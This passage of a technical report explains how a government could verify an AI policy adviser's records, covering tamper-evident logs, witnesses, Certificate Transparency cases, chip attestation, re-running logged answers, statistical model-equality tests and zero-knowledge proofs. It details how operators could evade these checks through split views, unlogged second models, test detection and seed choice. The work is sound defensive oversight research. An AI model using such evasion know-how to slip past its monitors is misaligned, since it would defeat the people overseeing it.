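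Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, because 8 = 2³. A log of a million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. The 32 assistants in the earlier storage estimate would reach a million entries in about a month. After a year they would have nearly 12 million, and the proof would need 24 hashes.

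A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier log head. Suppose the minister also kept yesterday's head, from when the log had six entries. Its root combined hash 1–4 with hash 5–6. The operator now supplies hash 1–4, hash 5–6 and hash 7–8. The software combines the first two and checks the result against yesterday's root. It then uses all three to compute today's root and checks that too. If the operator edited entry 2 overnight, today's tree contains a different hash 1–4, and in practice no single value for that hash will pass both checks.

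*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, shows that a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The specification also has the software add one prefix when it hashes an entry and a different prefix when it hashes a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair from inside the tree as an entry.

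### Ways round the log

Deleting entries from the end of a log leaves the remaining links intact. If the official in the port example deletes entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain, so the deletion doesn't show. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) demonstrated this weakness on a log of 10,000 events from a simulated AI agent. They edited or deleted an event at ten positions, and the hash chain alone exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last event because no later event stored that event's hash.

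The usual remedy is a heartbeat, an entry that the software writes at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened. After each heartbeat, the operator sends a new log head to the outsiders. If heartbeats are due every ten minutes and the latest head is an hour old, someone has stopped the log or is withholding the heads. An operator could still delete an entry and carry on with fresh heartbeats, but only if no outsider has yet received a head that covers the entry. The interval therefore limits how long an entry stays vulnerable. Heartbeats only work if somebody notices when one fails to arrive, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay by the operator among the limitations of their system. A power cut also stops the heartbeats, so the operator and the outsiders need to agree in advance how quickly the operator must explain a gap.

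An operator can also keep two versions of the log, leaving the line about the traffic forecast out of the inspector's copy but including it in the ministers'. Each copy has its own valid heads and proofs, so nobody can detect this deception, called a split view, by examining only one of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their log at ten positions, and checks on the log alone detected none of the forks. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could deceive users this way, but they leave the remedy out of their specification.

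Witnesses are the main remedy. A witness keeps the last log head it received and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't need to read the entries, and for a log of a million entries it downloads less than a kilobyte each time. Witnesses also exchange their log heads. If they find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, the signatures prove that the operator cheated or lost control of its key. Anyone with the operator's public key can check them.

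Ministers' software can then reject any log head that too few witnesses have countersigned. If there are *n* witnesses and a head needs *k* of their signatures, two conflicting heads can both pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one corrupt witness is enough for both heads to pass. Raising the threshold to four increases the number of corrupt witnesses needed to three, but any two witnesses could then halt the log by refusing to sign or going offline.

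Haber and Stornetta had already proposed a way to stop a forger from choosing friendly co-signers. The document's own hash selects, in effect at random, which *k* members of a large group must sign. If a fraction *p* of the group is willing to cheat, a forger has to try about (1/*p*)ᵏ versions of the document to get one whose selected signers are all cheats. With half the group corrupt and 40 signers, this comes to about a trillion versions. With 90% corrupt, the same protection takes roughly 260 signers. These numbers suit a large public network better than a secret government system, which might have five or ten witnesses. They also assume that members decide independently whether to cheat, while an autocrat might put pressure on all of them at once.

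An operator can backdate records if it sets the clock. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese company WoSign had backdated website certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete hash method. An agency whose port project has failed might want to produce a warning dated before the contract. It cannot insert the warning into a log whose heads the witnesses already hold, but it could claim to have kept the warning in a separate file. An outside timestamp helps because an independent service signs the file's hash together with the current time. Without that signature, an old date does not prove when the file was written.

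A timestamp only shows that a file existed by a certain time. As Haber and Stornetta note, the author may have written it much earlier. An agency could also prepare two opposite assessments in March, have both stamped, and later produce only the one that turned out to be right. Logging every answer in numbered order makes this harder, because both assessments would appear in the log. To show that an entry is not older than it seems, the software can include in it something nobody could have known in advance, such as the latest countersigned log head or that day's closing share prices.

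Someone who steals a signing key can sign a false record and date it to before the theft, when people still trusted the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore proposes that checkers use the time the record entered the public log and ignore the time written in the record.

None of these measures helps if an event never enters the log. An aide might consult a second copy of the adviser that isn't connected to the log, or an official might switch off logging for an afternoon. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them.

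Receipts make omission harder. The adviser's software first writes the answer to the log, obtains a signed receipt, and only then shows the answer to the minister. Ministers treat any advice without a receipt as unofficial. Anyone with a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the operator removed the entry or never added it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a program of this kind, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, for the automated decisions that allow or block a request to an AI system. A program that replies first and logs afterwards can crash in between and lose the evidence, so Beshane's receipts show whether the record had reached permanent storage before the reply went out.

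The operator still signs these receipts, whereas in Figuera's design the outside services that an AI agent uses do the signing. If the cabinet's adviser requested trade figures from a central bank's database, the bank's computer would sign a record of the request, encrypt it so that only the adviser's owner could read it, and publish the encrypted record in a log with witnesses. If the operator later denied that the adviser had looked at the figures, the bank would contradict the denial. Figuera compares the bank's role to that of a notary. But services may collude with the operator, and at present they have little reason to issue receipts. An agent that contacts no outside service also generates no receipts, so most of what a policy adviser does, such as reading documents already in its library and writing an assessment, would leave no record with anyone else.

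### Certificate Transparency

The best test of these ideas has come from website security, where public logs have operated for more than a decade. A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain, such as google.com. Browsers use it to tell the real site from an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates. Each browser has a list of authorities it accepts, and any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any site.

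In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed one for Google's domains and told neither the public nor the browser makers. An attacker then used that certificate to impersonate Google. Investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered it. The attack came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Most other site owners had no such protection. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

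Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, whose first specification appeared in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt and later adds the certificate to a Merkle tree. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate. Anyone may download the logs, and site owners can search them for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues explain that anyone holding a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof from the log, and that failure to provide one is evidence against the log.

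In September 2015 Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. An authority owned by Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created it. Symantec described it as a test, dismissed several employees and at first reported 23 such certificates. After Google and others found more, Symantec reported another 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. The inquiry that followed raised doubts about at least 30,000 certificates. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates, and Mozilla and Apple took similar steps. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

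The logs revealed the wrongly issued certificates, and the browser makers punished Symantec for issuing them. Laurie and colleagues write that the logs do not themselves prevent misissuance, and their specification does not cover what people should do about it. Google, Mozilla and Apple could act because Symantec depended on them far more than the reverse. Website owners could buy certificates elsewhere, but so many had to switch that Chrome spread the change over 2018.

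The browsers also made the logs hard to avoid. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack timestamps from approved logs. Someone who broke into a certificate authority today and made a false certificate for google.com would have to log it for Chrome to accept it, and Google would then find it in the log. For an AI adviser, the nearest equivalent would be display software that shows a minister only answers that have a receipt. But the agency that runs the adviser probably runs that software too, whereas Symantec had no control over Chrome.

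Publishing a record does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service that helps computers find websites. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs the service and sells log monitoring to its customers, admitted that its own alerts had failed. A cabinet adviser's log might have only a handful of interested readers, compared with thousands for certificate logs.

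### Logs for AI systems

Several groups have recently applied these methods to AI systems. Their measurements are not directly comparable because they used different computers and recorded different things.

| System | Time to record an event | Tampering detected in tests | Evidence held outside the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani's AuditWeave | 22 microseconds | 2,000 of 2,000 alterations | None |
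| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds | All edits, deletions, reorderings and forks | Hashes on a public blockchain |
| Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | 0.14 milliseconds, or 16 if safely stored first | No overall rate given | None |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric* | Too small to separate from normal variation | 3 of 3 kinds of tampering | Witnesses and outside timestamps, at an experimental stage |

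Speed is not a serious obstacle for any of them. Even when RuntimeGuard-AI V2 waited for each record to reach permanent storage, it handled about 240 records a second, enough to log the imagined cabinet adviser's 32,000 daily answers in a little over two minutes. A language model usually takes seconds to write an answer, so a minister would not notice a delay of 16 milliseconds.

The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look. Nakrani edited, deleted, reordered or inserted events and then checked the chain without first recomputing the later hashes, which a competent operator would do. Nakrani says the result follows from the design and the test only confirms that the software works. The Agent Flight Recorder detected forks only when the researchers compared the forked log with hashes they had already posted on a blockchain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a changed field, a missing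 seal and an altered timestamp, but not split views, which NovaFabric's witnesses are meant to prevent. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness, the holder of RuntimeGuard-AI's signing key could show different histories to different people or suppress records the program has not yet sealed.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's most useful results concern missing records. In an early version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, and the software gave no error message. A check for tampering would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had altered anything. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by listing in advance the kinds of evidence each run should produce and comparing the list with the log. After repairs, the runs contained on average 65% of the listed kinds, partly because the software still cannot capture some of them.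 In a later trial, NovaFabric's server reported success for 41,774 uploads and stored the files, but wrote nothing to its index.

An operator who wanted to hide who approved a change could create the same gap deliberately and call it a bug. The people who check an adviser's log should therefore test it as Seyedkazemi Ardebili did, by making changes and asking questions whose log entries they can predict. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that attestation, explained in the next section, could make the recorder harder to bypass.

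NovaFabric's documentation is also unusually explicit about whom its users have to trust, including the people who run the recording software, the timestamp service, the log's operator and its witnesses, and above all whoever holds the signing key. The key holder can sign a false record that no later check will reveal.

### A public blockchain or a few witnesses

A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers around the world copy and extend under common rules. It can hold an adviser's log heads where the operator can't delete them. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone they all trust. Anyone with the relevant record and its proof can check them against the hash on the blockchain, even if the operator has shut down.

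The cost of posting log heads depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues grouped events into batches of 100 and posted one hash per batch. They estimated that 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, but only $2.30 on a secondary network that processes transactions and later settles them on Ethereum. At the same prices, posting one log head an hour would cost about $60,000 a year on the main network or $20 on the secondary one. These figures are rough because fees vary widely. Many secondary networks also depend on a single company to put transactions in order, and an outage at that company would delay the log heads.

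A blockchain stores whatever the operator sends. The smart contract in the Agent Flight Recorder, about 30 lines of code, records each hash and a reference to the previous one but does not receive the events themselves, so someone else has to obtain the records and check them. The operator could also post a second history from another account, so everyone needs to know in advance which account is the official one. A private blockchain, such as the one Moscow used for online voting, is only as independent as the people who run its computers.

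A small group of witnesses can demand a consistency proof before they sign, ask why a log head is late, and tell ministers or the press if the answer doesn't satisfy them. The work takes very little computing, so the expense is mostly staff time. But a government can threaten or bribe five witnesses much more easily than it can alter a large public blockchain, and some witnesses may lose interest after a few quiet years. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor, although they did not test one against their own system.

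Witnesses seem the better foundation for a cabinet's adviser, because somebody has to ask questions when a proof fails or a log head doesn't arrive. The operator or any witness could also post the countersigned heads on a public blockchain for about $20 a year. If the government later replaced all the witnesses, their successors could not countersign a rewritten history without contradicting the hashes already posted.

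## Proving that the recorded system gave the advice

A log can be complete, unaltered and countersigned by every witness and still describe a different system from the one advising ministers. The operator could hash an honest model every night and record the result while sending the ministers' questions to another model. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe the same weakness in audits, where a provider can deploy a different model from the one the auditor certified and users have no way to tell.

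Users can miss even obvious faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped its models from choosing the most likely words. The bug went undetected for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A slanted assessment of a port would be much harder to notice.

There are four main ways to link an answer to the recorded configuration. A chip can certify which software it is running. A checker can re-run old questions, or statistically compare the live adviser's answers with those of a trusted copy. The operator can also supply a mathematical proof that the recorded configuration produced the answer.

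### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software its server is running. As the server starts up, the chip hashes each layer of software before that layer runs, from the firmware to the program that serves the model. It keeps the hashes where later software can't overwrite them, and signs them on request with a private key that never leaves the chip. The checker usually sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign with the hashes, so the operator can't reuse an old statement. If the signed hashes match those in the log, the server is running the recorded software.

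The best-known large system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone first assembles a request from the prompt, the desired model and some settings. It contacts Apple's data centre through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. The data centre offers a few available servers without receiving the user's identity. The phone then checks each server's certificate and its attested software hashes, which must match a release in a public append-only log. Finally, it encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

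The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while they are running. Apple's engineers cannot log in to them remotely. Apple also promised to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days, so outside researchers can look for hidden functions. A bad release could run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it, though its hash would be in the log from the start.

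A cabinet's adviser would need to keep a record of each request, whereas Private Cloud Compute deletes requests after answering them. The operator could include the logging program in the software that the chip hashes. Switching off the log would then change the attested hashes, and ministers' devices would stop sending questions. In Apple's design the prompt arrives with the request, so the server's software hashes don't cover it. An adviser's system prompt and documents would have to be part of the attested software or be hashed by it before use. Otherwise an official could add the line about the traffic forecast and every attestation would still pass.

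Users of Private Cloud Compute also have to trust Apple, which signs the server software and writes the phone software that checks it. An agency with the same control over a cabinet's adviser could approve a slanted version, log it and run it with valid attestations. The log would at least show that the version had changed, if ministers' devices made the check.

Apple's designers assumed that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server and defeat some of its protections. Apple therefore photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again when it arrives at the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple's management has formally asserted that its controls over this preparation of servers were effective between May 2025 and April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Requests also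 reach the data centre without the user's identity, so an attacker who had broken into one server couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This defence works well when there are millions of users, but it would work poorly for a group of 30 ministers because their questions alone may identify them.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two separate suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's chip should not be enough to forge it. One of these chips is Google's Titan, which Google Cloud uses to check that a machine started with the right software. Apple still approves all the software. A government could similarly require chips from suppliers in two different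 countries.

Published research has shown that physical possession of a machine can be enough to undermine its attestation, and a state that owns the data centre can give its specialists as much time with the machines as they need. Attestation therefore protects better against an aide or a foreign intruder than against the leader.

Chips can also provide evidence of how a model was made. Aguirre and Millet demonstrated a system that uses a security chip, already present in most servers, to bind a model's final weights to the data and code that produced them. This could help a government check a supplier's account of how it adapted a model. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it.

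### Re-running old questions

A checker who doesn't trust the operator's chips can rerun a logged query on their own computer. They load the recorded prompt, documents and settings into a copy of the model held in escrow by someone outside the agency, then compare its answer with the logged one. If another model or a hidden instruction produced the original answer, the two should differ.

The two answers often differ even when everyone is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a large model the same input 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely next word, so chance should have played no part, but the model produced 80 different answers.

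The same model can answer the same question differently because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such sums for every word. Servers usually process several people's questions in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that answers differ mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Most rounding differences are too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on the earlier ones.

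One remedy is software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the lab's version reduced the number of words a server could produce by about 20%. DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own version.

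Cankaya's alternative is to leave the serving software as it is and record the conditions that affect rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, how the operator divides the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. With the first four fixed and the batch size known, repeated runs matched to the last bit. An adviser's manifest already covers the weights and the software, so the operator would need to add only the chip type, the division among chips, and the batch size, which is one whole number per step. If the adviser picks its words partly at random, the checker also needs the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices.

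The exceptions were some compressed models, whose results varied from run to run under identical conditions because their software adds numbers in whatever order parts of the chip finish. An operator with something to hide might choose such software, so the rules for the adviser should exclude it.

The checker doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several NVIDIA chips round numbers. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in an attention block (one of the repeated parts of a language model) from Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. The program does not yet handle the "mixture-of-experts" designs that most leading models use, but Cankaya's inspection of one such design suggests that it needs no new kinds of arithmetic.

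Requiring answers to match exactly would make a suspicious difference harder to excuse, because the operator could not blame rounding, as it could if an approximate match were enough, and would have to explain either a false record or a fault.

The same rounding problem affects the adviser's document search, which usually represents each passage as a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers resemble those of the question. Someone could alter the numbers so that the search never finds the sceptical traffic forecast, while leaving the forecast's text and the signature on it intact. A checker can recompute the numbers from the text, but *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that the results differ even without tampering, by about 0.0000001 in one common format and by up to 0.03 in a heavily compressed one. For compressed indexes, it proposes compressing the recomputed numbers in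 the same way and comparing the resulting codes, with a small margin for borderline cases. Re-running the model on the documents saved in the log would not expose this tampering, because the forecast would be missing from the second run as well.

### Allowing for honest differences

If the operator hasn't recorded the batch sizes, or the checker can't reproduce the chips' rounding, the checker needs a test that tolerates small differences. Karvonen and colleagues developed one called Token-DiFR. The model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends entirely on the seed, so a checker who has the seed can recreate it.

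The checker feeds the question and the logged answer into the trusted model together. This is quicker than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. For each position the checker calculates

gap = (score + noise of the checker's choice) − (score + noise of the logged token).

Suppose the checker's model gives "recommended" the highest total, 5.20, but the log contains "justified", which has a total of 5.19. The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If "justified" had a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.10, which rounding would be unlikely to explain. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

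In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider and checker were both honest. The researchers then altered the system in various ways and measured detection by AUC, allowing no more than 1% of honest batches to raise a false alarm. An AUC of 1 means that the test separates honest from altered systems perfectly. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Subtler changes to the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

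The test was weaker when honest providers used different chips from the checker. For the largest of the three models, it then did not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or a fault that chose one token in a hundred at random from the two most likely candidates. Either matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good results. Most of the changes tested were technical faults. A different model or a line about traffic forecasts would probably alter the text more, at least on relevant questions, but the researchers didn't test political or economic slants.

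*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal numbers instead. As the model writes, the operator's software saves the last layer's 128 largest values every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The software compresses each set into 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token assessment would need about 8 kilobytes. The checker later recomputes the values and looks for differences above set limits. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found it less dependable because its single set of limits missed some small changes in precision. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compares a compressed sample of the internal numbers and detected 4-bit rounding from only two tokens.

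The company that developed TOPLOC has also put it to practical use, checking results from computers it didn't control while training a model called INTELLECT-2. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking the results was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The checkers could inspect a random sample and penalise invalid work. Since nobody knew which results they would choose, the people running the computers had a reason to be honest every time.

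Methods that check only a model's internal numbers cannot show whether the model wrote the text. An official could write the port assessment by hand, feed it through the genuine model and save the resulting numbers. They would match perfectly, because they show only how the model processes a given text. Token-DiFR closes this loophole by checking that the model would have picked those words with the given random seed. But the operator must not be able to choose the seed freely, or an aide could keep trying seeds until the adviser recommended the port. The software could derive the seed from the entry number and the latest countersigned log head.

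### How many answers to check

Re-running every answer would take a second system about as large as a good part of the first. A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose a fraction *p* of the logged answers came from another system, and re-running always exposes them. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the answers came from elsewhere, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 299 checks all miss them is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the checker has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% came from elsewhere, the checker needs about 3,000 answers for the same assurance. The size of a large log hardly affects these numbers, so 299 checks work about as well for a year's 12 million answers as for one day's 32,000.

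Recomputing the answers would take little hardware. Cankaya estimates that for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, three large processors could recompute 3,200 typical exchanges a day. The estimate rises to about 30 processors once the work of imitating the chips' rounding is included. At that rate, 299 answers would occupy about three processors for a day.

The calculation assumes a perfect test. If re-running exposed only 80% of the substituted answers, the checker would need 373 checks instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, 299 checks would produce about three false alarms and, if 1% of answers were substituted, about three real detections. The checker couldn't tell them apart without examining them more closely, which is a good reason to record enough for an exact re-run.

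The checker also has to choose the sample after the witnesses have received the log head, and in a way the operator can't predict. If the operator knew the choice in advance, it could use the recorded model only for those answers.

Random sampling is good at catching widespread substitution but poor at catching a single substituted answer, however important. If somebody diverted only the port question, one of 32,000 questions that day, 299 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of including it. The checker should therefore re-run every answer that supports a major decision and use the random sample for the rest. A minister who doubts an answer should be able to have it re-run too.

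### Tests that need only questions

Some checkers may have no access to the log or the data centre but can question the adviser. They can test whether its answers look like those of the recorded system.

A simple version could have helped at America.gov. Suppose a reporter had asked about the 2020 election 20 times on launch day and got 2 refusals, then asked 20 more times the next day and got 12. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The reporter could have largely ruled out luck, but not a switch between Gemini and Grok. The stored answers would have complicated the test, because 20 copies of one stored reply count as a single observation. The reporter would have had to vary the wording or wait for the stored answers to refresh.

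Differences in ordinary prose are harder to measure than refusals, which can be counted. Gao and colleagues proposed Model Equality Testing in 2024 to measure these differences. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the checker collects answers to the same prompts from the live service and a trusted copy, then measures how similar the texts are, character by character or token by token. If the two systems are the same, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers about as much as it resembles other answers from its own system. The test needs no access to the service's internal numbers.

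The Rank-based Uniformity Test, a 2025 successor by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer per prompt from the live service and typically 100 from the trusted copy. The checker uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the live answer among the copy's answers. If the systems are the same, the live answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. Since the live service receives each prompt only once, the prompts look more like normal use.

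Cross-entropy, a simpler statistic, measures how unlikely the live answers are, on average, under the trusted model. Karvonen and colleagues found that it needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as coarser rounding. When they adjusted an altered model's temperature until its cross-entropy matched the unaltered model's, the test did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

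The bigger problem for a cabinet is a tamperer who changes the advice on only one subject. The line about the sponsor's traffic forecast would not affect answers about schools or hospitals, so a general set of test questions would probably miss it. An operator who recognised the test could also send it to the unaltered model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. Test questions should therefore come from ministers' ordinary accounts, look like routine business and cover the decisions someone might want to influence.

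### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running an answer requires a copy of the model, which a government or its supplier may refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model. The operator first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer under examination, the operator then produces a proof that these weights turn the recorded question into the recorded answer. The checker verifies the proof with ordinary software. If the operator used other weights, it can't feasibly produce a valid proof.

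The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to produce. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, one early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token assessment would take about a month.

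A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on a single NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest that any of these researchers cite. Cankaya points out that a single pass can cover the whole of a finished text, and zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce proofs for 299 answers in less than three days. Ong and colleagues conclude that checking one long answer would take weeks, but they multiply zkLLM's times by 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate proof for every token.

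The proving time for larger models is less certain. In zkLLM's tests, making the model 100 times larger made proving take about ten times as long. If this held for a model with 1.3 trillion parameters, 299 proofs would occupy 28 chips for a day, which a government could easily afford. This is a long extrapolation, however, and a model of that size wouldn't fit in one chip's memory.

These proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the version of the model in the proof may occasionally choose a different word from the one in the log. The operator could run the whole-number version for everyone or allow small differences, as DiFR does. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside a proof. Most current systems also require the operator to disclose the model's general design, such as its number of layers, though not its weights.

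Like the log itself, these proofs can't reveal advice from an unrecorded second model.

### A design that trusts no shared chip

In a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Cankaya also tries to address unrecorded use. The paper describes how rival states such as the United States and China could check each other's AI data centres under a treaty. The design is a draft with many open questions, and nobody has built the whole system.

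Small devices on the cables into and out of a group of servers hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, the party that wants the evidence. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contained. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching traffic onto an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, which re-run the work and check it against the agreed rules. If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the two sides investigate, since a technical fault could also be the cause.

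At least three sets of computers re-run the question: one the owner trusts, one the verifier trusts and one supplied by a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless the sets' results agree. Each set may use fast commercial chips that nobody fully trusts, because a simpler computer gives the chips the question but not the recorded result, so they can't fake a match.

Cankaya's design assumes strict physical security rather than relying on attestation alone, because no accepted method can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw and a state may be able to tamper with chips before they arrive. The parties continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters, the equipment they touch and the cables to the monitoring devices. Sensors monitor for radio or sound signals that could carry data without using the cables, and inspectors open randomly chosen parts.

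A foreign power might obtain such access through a treaty, but it is hard to see who within a country would obtain it from the ruler. The design also depends on the owner wanting to hide any cheating. If a ruler simply sends the inspectors away, everyone can see that the hashes have stopped, but the system can no longer be used to check the advice. The devices cover only the data centre where they are installed, so they would miss a second adviser in another building.

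A government that adopted part of this design would still have to choose among the four basic methods, or combine them.

| Method | Cost | What the checker has to trust | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Little extra computing, but suitable chips and specially designed software | The chip makers, whoever approves the software, and whoever guards the machines | Ministers, if the agency doesn't control the devices that make the check |
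| Re-running logged questions | About three processors for a day to check 299 answers exactly, by Cankaya's estimate | The checker's own computers, the escrowed copy, and the completeness of the log | A body that may hold the model and read the cabinet's questions |
| Statistical tests | Many questions, and often about 100 comparison answers for each | That the operator doesn't recognise the test | Anyone who may question the adviser and has a trusted copy or enough earlier answers |
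| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 13 minutes on one chip per answer for a 13-billion-parameter model; uncertain for the largest | The mathematics, the proof software, and the completeness of the log | An outsider who may not see the model, if the operator agrees to produce proofs |

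## What a changed record shows and what an unchanged one misses

Suppose the log is intact and the recorded system did give the advice, but the system prompt has a new hash. The verifier, the person or body that checks the records, can tell that someone edited the prompt between two dates, but not whether an official fixed a security hole or carried out an order to make the system flatter the leader.

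A busy agency might change the configuration three times a week, or about 150 times a year. Few verifiers will study every change with equal care, so a tamperer is more likely to escape notice by putting a political edit in a routine update.

The model may also change without the agency's knowledge if a supplier hosts it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after the first round, suppliers had retired two of the four models tested and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadline in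 both cases that Facchini could check. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year.

### Telling maintenance from retuning

The verifier can start with the log entry for the change, which gives a reason and names the approver. "Improve quality" is useless as a reason because it fits any edit. "Stop the adviser from citing withdrawn statistics" is better because the verifier can use it to predict which answers will change and which won't. If the adviser's answers also become more supportive of the port, someone has to explain why. Even if the entry is false, the verifier has a named person to question.

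Next, the verifier compares the old and new prompts line by line, which requires the texts themselves, not just their hashes. A diff tool instantly marks every addition and deletion, so the line about the sponsor's traffic forecast would be obvious. The method also works for settings and lists of filtered words, but not for retrained weights, which nobody can read.

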